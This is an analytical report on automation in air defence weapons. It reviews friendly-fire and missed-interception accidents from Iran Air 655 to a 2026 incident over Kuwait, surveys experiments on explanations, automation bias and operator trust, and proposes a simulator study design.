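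Operators approve each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, but can only veto shots in its automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on its author's more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist, much of it for the US Army. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, with few points at which operators can influence an engagement. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly.

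Aegis combines a warship's radar, displays and missiles into one system, and can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. It can run automatically in some circumstances, but a captain decided to fire in both Aegis accidents described below.

Close-in weapons such as the Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are a ship's last defence, and in automatic mode the crew can only supervise them. Bode and Watts report that the Goalkeeper and several similar systems take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. In that time, a person might manage to press a stop button but could hardly find out what the object was. They argue that even where the rules require an operator's approval, it can become only a brief chance to object once the system is running at machine speed. This matters because the Pentagon exempts many supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

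### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47, and the captain decided to fire four minutes later.

The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but Aegis showed the aircraft climbing. Bode and Watts, who draw on the Pentagon's investigation and later studies, think the mistake probably began with a change of track number. Aegis first gave the airliner the number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131, and 4474 passed to an American attack aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know about the change, and anyone who looked up the old number would have found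 a descending plane. The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the airliner's altitude on the display, but didn't.

The ship's crew also sent radio warnings and took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. The pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The hypothetical airfield battery's rule contains the same mistake, but the ship's crew made it on the spot.

The Pentagon's investigators concluded that Aegis had performed as designed. It could not determine aircraft types, so the crew had to judge them, and the investigators thought stress had probably impaired the crew's judgement. Their account somewhat understates the designers' responsibility. If a system can reassign a track number during an engagement without the captain noticing, its display has a specification error. After a seven-year research project, the Navy changed the displays to remove obvious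 sources of error.

A nearby frigate, the Sides, received the same radar data over a data link. Its captain held fire because the aircraft wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft, and its specialists identified the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The information needed to spare the airliner therefore existed. The comparison doesn't show that automation caused the error, because the Sides lacked Aegis but also wasn't one of the two ships in the gunfight.

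The crew of the Vincennes also had reason to fear waiting. In May 1987, the captain of the American frigate Stark decided not to engage an Iraqi jet that the ship had been observing for an hour. The jet fired two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its commanders in the area more freedom to shoot.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery covering the area never fired at it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error.

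Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To convert the count to seconds, the software multiplied it by 0.1. A computer that works in binary can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write one third exactly as a decimal:

$$0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011\ldots_2$$

The software kept 23 binary places and dropped the rest. In effect it multiplied by

$$\frac{838{,}860}{2^{23}} \approx 0.0999999046,$$

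which is too small by about 0.0000000954. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 0.0000000954 \approx 0.34 \text{ seconds}.$$

A Scud flying at 1,700 metres per second covers almost 600 metres in that time.

After detecting an object, Patriot calculated where the object should be next and checked only a small region around that point. Its clock was wrong by a third of a second, so it checked the wrong region, found nothing and dropped the track. An operator can veto a shot that the software proposes, but in this case the software did not propose one.

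The error might have been harmless if every part of the program had shared it, because tracking depends on the difference between two times. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in some places and missed others. After this incomplete repair, the program was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which made its tracking worse.

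The designers had also expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours. After eight hours the clock was off by less than three hundredths of a second, and restarting the system reset the error to zero. Data from Israel had revealed the problem two weeks before the Scud attack. The Army warned crews about "very long run times" without telling them how long that was, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

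This software fault is unusually easy to explain, and anyone with the code and a calculator could have found it in advance. But nobody seems to have found it until the system had been in service for seven years. Exposing it would have taken a test many hours long, and the testers would have needed a reason to run one.

### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The two accidents happened in quite different ways, although both are usually described as failures of the automatic mode.

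The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The British inquiry, as Bode and Watts quote it, found that the criteria for this classification were based on the many such missiles "available worldwide" rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an identification query and got no reply. The inquiry listed several causes, including the serviceability of the Tornado's transponder and the battery's identification procedures, firing doctrine and crew training. It also listed "autonomous" battery operation, which in air defence can mean that a unit is working separately from the wider network.

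The broad criteria were a specification error because they could match a friendly jet, but they had a purpose. If engineers describe a missile too precisely, the software will ignore one that flies a little slower or arrives from an unexpected angle, which could be fatal for a crew under attack from an unfamiliar missile. Limiting the category to Iraq's known missiles would have been a sensible compromise for a war in Iraq.

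The British inquiry found that this Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage, not the few seconds that people often say crews have. A minute is long enough to make a phone call, so lack of time can't fully explain what happened. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision, according to *Army of None*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that Bode and Watts cite. The crew had no good reason to doubt the system's classification, and had learned not to look for one. The inquiry noted that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

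After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before any launch. Hawley describes how they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But with the batteries in automatic mode, making a launcher ready was the same as ordering it to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor turned on its own seeker near the predicted position, found no ballistic missile, and hit the F-18.

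The precaution itself created the danger, because two settings that each made sense had a combined effect that the director either didn't know or didn't remember under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and the board does seem to have judged the decision with hindsight. It would have been better to ask why a command that sounded like preparation could launch a missile.

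### Two airliners and missing information

Two later disasters involved Russian-designed systems, and there is much less public evidence about how the crews used them. In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon. The launch vehicle apparently operated without the larger radar and command vehicle that normally accompany it, and its crew probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Nobody has established publicly whether the launcher was in manual or automatic mode.

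In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran's forces were expecting an American attack, and an Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, couldn't reach superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to decide. Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher without realigning it properly, which put its headings off by more than 100 degrees. Canada and Ukraine rejected the Iranian investigation as inadequate. If the alignment finding is right, even the most careful engagement rule would have relied on a wrong heading.

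Bode and Watts suspect that the Tor was in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, automatic classification might have saved the aircraft. But they also cite a description of the Tor's automatic mode according to which the system targets everything it doesn't recognise as friendly. In that case, it would have fired anyway.

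### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had targeted a third jet but didn't fire on it.

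Houthi forces in Yemen had been launching drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night. People on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile.

Two systems should have corrected this. Link 16, a data network that shares the positions of ships and aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours earlier that evening. The friend-or-foe system was also faulty, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. They therefore couldn't have known that a missing reply wasn't evidence about the jets. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly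 before firing.

The crew also made serious mistakes. The War Zone reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes. After the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so a fast order could at best have prevented the attack on the second jet.

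Investigators concluded that, given the information available, the commanding officer's decision to shoot was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Navy relieved him of command about a month after the accident.

Software contributed too. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with how Aegis handled friend-or-foe information affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis since the accident. Yet the summary of findings in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only a lack of joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The release does not mention that the identification equipment had failed.

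### Friendly fire in 2026

Another accident still has no published explanation. On 1 March 2026, US Eastern time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the cause was under investigation, but did not name the weapon. The accident shows that friendly jets are still at risk, but it is not yet evidence about automation.

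Friendly fire can happen without an air defence system. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports preliminary American findings that an F-16 was lost on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft".

The table sorts the causes of the air defence accidents. Most accidents had several causes, and the order of those causes is a matter of judgement.

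| Accident | Who or what decided | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain | Crew; specification of the display |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Software, which dropped the track | Code; vague instructions to crews |
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew, relying on the software's classification | Specification; identification signals; training |
| F-18, 2003 | Software, after an order with an unintended effect | Settings; false radar track; crew |
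| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | Unclear | Probably missing data links; crew |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Probably the crew | Settings; communications; crew |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | The captain | Crew; data links and identification signals; code |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | No published finding |

The Dhahran failure was the only one caused mainly by a coding error. The great strength of hand-written software is that its code can be checked against its requirements, but such checks would have done little about most of the other causes.

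### Boredom, panic and rote drills

Hawley wasn't surprised by the events of 2003. In studies before Patriot entered service, he and his colleagues had found its automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army first instructed crews not to use the mode at all. That changed in 1991, when crews faced Scuds. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army became convinced that the mode worked. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 about the likely consequences, and in 2004 a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong.

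The general in charge of the Army's air defence school described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a screen for hours when nothing unusual happens. If something does happen, they have to work out what is going on, and the missile may arrive before they finish. They also tend to stop checking a system that has worked correctly for a long time. Psychologists have measured this tendency in the laboratory too.

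Patriot's training made this worse. The Army's own board criticised it for rewarding "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley compares the crews with the software, saying that both handled expected cases but were prone to fail in unexpected ones. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the regulations require. American law had called for an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences could fire, but nobody had defined the phrase clearly, and the Army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

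The Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and trainees now practise questioning the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley still found the training too short, and soldiers were leaving the consoles before they became experts. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews continued to make the same kinds of mistakes.

Hawley is a participant describing his own warnings, and he gives no error rates for better and worse trained crews. His account still deserves more weight than most explanations of accidents, because he wrote the prediction down eleven years in advance. He thinks specialists in human performance can foresee the kinds of errors that will occur, but not how many or when.

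### The argument that control wore away

To put accidents like these into a longer history, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 systems that defend an area, and six that intercept ballistic missiles. They used public sources to describe each system's automated functions and upgrades and, where possible, its reaction time and how many targets it can handle at once. They then studied failures of the Aegis, Buk, Tor and Patriot systems in detail.

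Bode and Watts argue that no government decided to take people out of air defence decisions. Each upgrade gave the machine one more task, usually because threats had become faster. Eventually operators had little to do in normal operation, but were still expected to perform the impossibly complex task of catching rare mistakes by a system whose reasoning they could no longer follow. Bode and Watts add that armed forces came to treat this as normal. Diplomats might therefore agree on a demanding standard of human control when armed forces already accept a much weaker one in practice.

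To prevent this, Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand the situation around them and how the weapon selects targets, including its known weaknesses. The law would also require that operators be able to question the weapon's output and abort the attack. These requirements don't mention machine learning and fit a hand-coded weapon as written.

The catalogue supports part of the argument by showing that automation is widespread and very fast. It can't show how much control crews exercise, because reaction times describe what a system can do in automatic mode, not how often crews use that mode. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the rules of engagement are mostly secret and that manufacturers may exaggerate, and call their entries indicative. None of the four detailed studies concerns a close-in gun, so for those weapons the argument rests almost entirely on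 the six-second figure.

Human control of Patriot also declined less steadily than the thesis suggests. The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode, relied on it after 1991, and lost most of its freedom to use it in 2003. After the second fratricide, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley reports that this restriction was still in place in 2017. It restored human control, but a request for permission can take longer than a ballistic missile needs to arrive.

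### What the accidents leave out

The failures that Bode and Watts studied can't show whether automation makes mistakes more likely. They chose some of their cases because they were famous disasters, and nobody investigates the times a battery correctly held its fire against friendly aircraft. Researchers would need to know how often automated and less automated systems faced similar choices and how often each got them wrong, but no public source has these numbers.

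The best-known figure for Patriot in the 2003 invasion is that two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were fratricides. With so few cases, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. The figure also leaves out every aircraft that the batteries tracked but didn't attack. If they tracked friendly aircraft 20,000 times during the campaign, which is an invented number, the rate would be one fratricide per 10,000 tracks. A commander deciding whether to trust a launch would need the first rate, while a pilot who has to fly past the battery would care more about the second.

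Successful interceptions are also hard to count. According to official statistics after the 1991 war, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the overall rate below 9 per cent. Part of the difference came from counting an interception whenever a Patriot exploded close enough to a Scud, whether or not it destroyed the warhead.

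Defenders of automation can also point to people who died because a weapon didn't fire, as on the Stark, where a person watched the attacker for an hour and did not shoot. An accident record made up mostly of wrongful shootings will make caution look safer than it is. Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed.

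Another objection is that people caused several of these accidents. The captain of the Vincennes ignored a correct display, and the captain of the Gettysburg had enough information to hold fire. Bode and Watts reply that blaming the operator is convenient because it spares everyone from examining how the machine influenced the decision. They have a point, and the Navy's press release about the Gettysburg is a good example. But taken too far, their reply would count every wrong shot against automation, whether the system was in automatic mode or a person fired from an automated console, and no accident could ever count in automation's favour. Yet the crew of the Vincennes would have done better to believe the computer about the airliner's altitude.

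These accidents probably show how supervision breaks down, but not how often. Knowing how it breaks down is useful to someone designing a weapon or a training course, but it doesn't settle whether an army should automate more or less.

### How much the readable rules helped

Hand-written rules were most useful after the accidents. Auditors could trace the Dhahran failure to one multiplication, and the British inquiry could identify the criteria that led the system to classify a Tornado jet as a missile. Engineers then knew what to change, which helps the next crew. The findings also help courts and families who want to know what happened.

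The rules gave the crews almost no control during the engagements. Patriot used more than 3.5 million lines of code to manage air battles, far too many for a lieutenant to read. A short warning that the software sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles would have been more useful. The Army knew about the problem before the war, but Bode and Watts report that it treated the fault as a software matter and kept promising a technical fix instead of explaining the weakness to the operators. A legal duty to make the system explainable "by relevant personnel" might have changed nothing, since an engineer could have explained the criteria. The duty would have had to require someone to tell the crew where the criteria fail.

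Operators also need to know what state the system is in, not just its rules. The tactical director in the F-18 case may well have known how automatic mode worked, but needed to know that the batteries were in it. The sailors on the Gettysburg needed to know that their identification system was broken. A plain status message could have provided both facts, and it would serve the same purpose for a weapon with a neural network.

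Readable code doesn't guarantee that anyone finds the faults in time, either. The Aegis problem with friend-or-foe information affected ships across the fleet, but it emerged only during sustained combat, decades after Aegis first went to sea.

### Why the record says little about trained models

None of the official findings described here attributes an accident to a trained model. Bode and Watts write that Patriot's targeting algorithm "was trained on a data set" that was too general, but the British finding they cite is only that the criteria were based on missiles from around the world, as one would expect if people had written the rules from a list. They also explain the system's brittleness partly by citing a critique of deep learning. But Hawley called Patriot's older engagement logic brittle too, so brittleness is not unique to machine learning.

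A trained classifier might have done better with the Tornado. If its developers had given it many radar recordings of jets returning to base, it could have learned differences between a Tornado and a missile that no engineer had thought to write down. Or it might have learned to rely on the transponder reply, as the invented airfield classifier did, and made the same mistake. Nobody can tell from the accident which would have happened, because no such classifier was in use.

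The problems with people and equipment would probably carry over to learned weapons. Boredom, a dead data link and a launcher pointing the wrong way don't depend on how engineers made the software. The investigations would be harder, though. With a recorded radar track, investigators could rerun a frozen classifier and confirm that it scored the Tornado as a missile. But they would not find a line in the specification requiring it to consider every anti-radiation missile in the world, and they might have to retrain the model several times before they knew what to fix.

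## What experiments show about explanations and supervision

Researchers can test whether a different explanation on the screen would help a crew do better by giving two groups the same task and changing only what each group sees. Accident reports don't allow this comparison, because each accident happens only once. Most of the relevant experiments concern people who receive advice from a computer, not people who supervise a weapon, which limits what they can show about weapon crews.

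### Explaining a rule and explaining a classifier

Engineers can have a rule-based system record a trace, a list of the conditions it checked and the values it found. For the friendly jet with the dead transponder at the invented airfield, the trace would be:

- speed 280 metres per second, above 250: yes
- heading 4 degrees off the line, within 10: yes
- friendly reply: none
- result: fire

The trace costs almost nothing to produce, and anyone can check it against the rule.

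A trained classifier may return only a score, such as 0.97. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) distinguish two ways to make a trained model easier to understand. Developers can build a model simple enough to read, or add an explanation to a complex model afterwards. Many of these explanations are attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for the score. For an image classifier, an attribution map colours the pixels that received the largest shares.

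Attribution looks easy for the airfield's single neuron. Multiplying each input by its weight gives

$$z = -4 + 8.4 - 0.4 - 0 - 0.5 = 3.5,$$

where 8.4 comes from the jet's speed, −0.4 from its heading, 0 from the missing reply and −0.5 from the corridor. On this account, the battery fired because the jet was fast, and the dead transponder had nothing to do with it. But the same jet with a working transponder gets $z = -3.5$, and the whole difference of 7 comes from the reply.

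Both calculations are correct. The first compares the jet with an imaginary object whose inputs are all zero, and the second compares it with the same jet with the inputs it should have had. The designer of the attribution method has to choose the comparison, which determines whether an officer reads "high speed" or "no reply" on the screen.

A contrastive explanation gives a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the classifier would have held fire if the jet had replied or had flown slower than about 237 metres per second. An example-based explanation shows recorded cases that resemble the new one or that strongly influenced the model. Here it would mostly show fast, silent enemy aircraft, and a developer might notice that the recordings contain almost no silent friendly ones.

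### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the system reached its output. A trace is normally faithful because the program records the values it used, but it may not be if separate code writes the display. An engineer might change the speed threshold in the firing program and forget to update the text on the operator's screen. A faithful trace can also mislead. If a friendly reply arrives after the program has stopped waiting, the trace shows "none", as it does for a dead transponder.

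An attribution for a large network is an approximation, so developers need to test it. They can change the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the score changes. For the jet, adding a reply cuts the score from 0.97 to 0.03, while moving it out of the corridor only raises the score to 0.98. An explanation that identified the corridor as the main reason would fail this test. The test is less clear with images, because blanking out a tank's turret produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. Developers can also scramble the network's parameters. If the attribution map barely changes, it can't have described what the network learned.

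*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 136 participants in which imperfect explanations changed both how much people relied on an AI and how well they and the AI performed together.

### What each reader needs

A developer has weeks to find out where the system fails. Complete rules and traces from thousands of simulated flights are useful for this. For a classifier, attributions and training examples are also useful, even if they are only approximately right, because the developer can test any suspicion they raise.

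An operator with ten seconds can do little with a list of three conditions that the jet meets. A short warning that a silent aircraft is flying in the return corridor would be more useful, and a few lines of ordinary code could produce it for either battery.

The commander decides hours earlier whether to switch the battery to automatic. Traces and attribution maps describe single decisions, but the commander needs to know the battery's general weaknesses, for example that it fires at fast friendly aircraft whose transponders have failed. That information has to come from testing and past accidents.

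An accident investigator needs the recorded inputs, the settings, the exact software version and a copy of what the operator saw. With a hand-coded system, investigators can trace the decision to the rule that fired. With a frozen classifier, they can rerun the engagement and change one input at a time, but only if someone has kept the model. Rerunning it is more informative than a saliency map the system saved at the time.

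A hand-coded system can be as opaque to the people supervising it as a neural network. A program with three rules produces a readable trace, but one with thousands may produce hundreds of lines for each decision, and the effect of one rule may depend on which others ran before it. In an old program, the trace may show a threshold of 250 when nobody remembers why the engineers chose it. Armies also have good reason to hide such thresholds from anyone who might reveal them to an enemy, perhaps even from foreign buyers and from their own crews, who would then have to supervise the system without seeing its rules.

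### Readable models and missed mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the common assumption that people who can see how a system works will catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear regression fitted to past sales, using either two features of the apartment or eight. It was therefore a learned model that people could read, much like the airfield neuron. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. All groups saw the same predictions for the same apartments.

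Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they were no more likely to follow the model's predictions when they were right. The crucial test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not.

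The second experiment replicated this result with lower prices. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model's, and the disadvantage disappeared. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned, except among participants who received a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked the strange apartment. The visible eight-feature formula also led to the worst results on several measures in the first two experiments.

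A silent jet in the return corridor is a similarly odd combination. An operator who reads that three conditions were satisfied may not ask why an enemy would use the friendly corridor. The apartment experiments suggest that the explanation should point out this oddity, with the full trace available on request.

The experiments also contain some evidence in favour of readable models. The researchers could design an apartment that fooled the model because they could read its formula. A developer can likewise read a weapon's rules and design situations that fool it. Other studies are more favourable to showing people how a system works. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who reviewed 89 experiments and found that transparency generally improved error rates, speed and situational awareness. But they also found signs that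 people may rely too much on a transparent model when it is wrong.

How designers present a rule matters even when the rule stays the same. In *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026) taught 186 people, nearly all without military experience, to classify vehicles approaching a simulated checkpoint. A vehicle with several occupants counted as civilian. A lone driver counted as a suicide attacker if the vehicle didn't slow down or there was another sign of a threat. Vehicles took about 17 seconds to arrive, or about 28 if they slowed down.

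One group learned the rule as a short decision tree that stops as soon as the answer is settled. Another learned a complete tree that always goes through all three questions, and a third learned a table of all eight combinations. The three formats always gave the same answer.

| Format | Median trials needed to learn it | Average error rate | Participants who later recalled it perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
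| Short tree | 47 | 10.1% | 93.5% |
| Complete tree | 52.5 | 12.6% | 79.0% |
| Risk table | 50.5 | 13.1% | 48.4% |

Keller and colleagues describe all the effects as large in their abstract, but most of their pairwise comparisons show small or medium ones. The difference in recall between the short tree and the table is the most impressive. However, they measured whether people applied the rule correctly, not whether they noticed when it was wrong. For example, the rule classifies a lone driver whose brakes have failed as an attacker in all three formats, so a participant with a perfect score would shoot that driver.

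### Too much trust, or too little

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in a security task, using a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Participants were told that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in testing, and a random draw determined whether the advice was right.

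People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer when the adviser was an AI. The chance peaked at 25 per cent for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

But about half the advice was right, so changing an answer isn't the same as automation bias. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with a first answer. The accuracy results are better evidence. Among people with low practice scores, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice.

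Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched from a right answer to a wrong one 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

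The cadets were about half as likely as the public to be misled. Their training may be the reason, but they were also volunteers from one academy, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested adviser more would be sensible in an army, but in this experiment the description didn't predict whether the advice was right.

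The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful. It says that it counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the number one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice:

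$$236 \times 5 \times \tfrac{4}{9} \approx 524.$$

If so, the "rejections" probably include people who were already right, received advice that agreed with them and had no reason to switch.

Stronger evidence of aversion comes from two experiments, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting aid. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many bystanders might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

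This result matters because lawyers and ethicists often assume that soldiers will rubber-stamp whatever a machine recommends. But closing the gap meant approving more of the AI's strikes, which is an improvement only if those strikes were justified. Shereshevsky himself stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

It is also uncertain whether soldiers behave this way in war. The study's paper mentions reports from Gaza that many operators approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. This passage is quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, a blog post about the study. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect.

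Other experiments have found that people trust machines too much when deciding whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot randomly disagreed with them, so high stakes don't always make people suspicious of machines. The results may differ because Holbrook's participants were unsure of what they had seen and had little else to go on, while the Israeli participants could read about the target and the expected harm.

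The Israeli result may not carry over to a weapon in automatic mode. When a strike needs approval, a soldier who distrusts the machine can prevent the strike by doing nothing. In automatic mode, the weapon fires unless someone stops it, so an operator who hesitates lets it fire. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment couldn't measure errors in which a person fails to act.

### Before the task or during it

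Explanations may work better if people receive them before they have to decide. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants tried to avoid collisions between simulated ships with help from an imperfect automated aid. In one experiment, the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used. People who knew this followed the aid more and performed better. In another, displaying the aid's confidence alongside each recommendation didn't help.

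People who supervise autonomous ships seem to like live explanations. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) tested contrastive explanations, which compared the ship's chosen course with alternatives. Participants generally found them useful, and one said the comparison made it easier to accept the proposed course in one of the trials. But in simple situations, a display without explanations was often enough. A favourable rating doesn't show that the explanation would help a supervisor reject a bad course.

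*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue, with and without time pressure. In 560 assessments with AI help, the experts changed 67 answers to agree with the AI. Of these changes, 29 corrected mistakes and 38 replaced right answers with wrong ones, so about 7 per cent of assessments showed automation bias. Time pressure didn't change this rate, although it seemed to make the errors larger. These are descriptive figures from a small sample, but they show that AI advice can mislead experts in work they know well.

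### The experiment nobody seems to have run

We found no experiment that compared how people supervise hand-coded and learned systems while keeping everything else the same. Keller and colleagues compared formats of a single rule, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed or hid the formula of a learned model, and Horowitz and Kahn compared an AI with a human. Claims that operators supervise written rules better or worse than trained models therefore have no direct experimental support.

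A good test would put trained air defence crews in a simulator with the battery in automatic mode. Crews would have ten seconds to veto each shot. In the first part, every crew would see the same engagements and decisions, but researchers would tell half the crews that engineers wrote the system's rules and the other half that the system learned from data. Any difference between the two groups would come from what they believed about the system.

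The second part would use a real rule-based system and a real classifier that fire the same number of wrong shots, but each would make its own characteristic mistakes. This would show whether crews catch one kind of mistake more easily. Some crews would see a trace or an attribution for each shot, some would be briefed beforehand on known weaknesses, and some would get neither. Researchers would count how many wrong shots and how many right shots the crews stopped. They would then give the logs to investigators and measure how long it took them to find the cause of each mistake.

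The test could also measure whether explanations change how responsible operators feel. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone supervision, offers a model. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action, and in the last trial every choice led to a crash. They then answered questions about moral responsibility.

Mistakes would have to be rare, or the crews would learn to expect them, and this makes the experiment expensive. If each operator meets one wrong shot, the number of operators needed in each of two groups is roughly

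$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of operators who stop it. This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. To tell 50 per cent from 70 per cent, researchers would need about 90 operators in each group. With two kinds of system and three kinds of explanation, that makes about 540. Few armies could spare so many, but several allies might manage it together.

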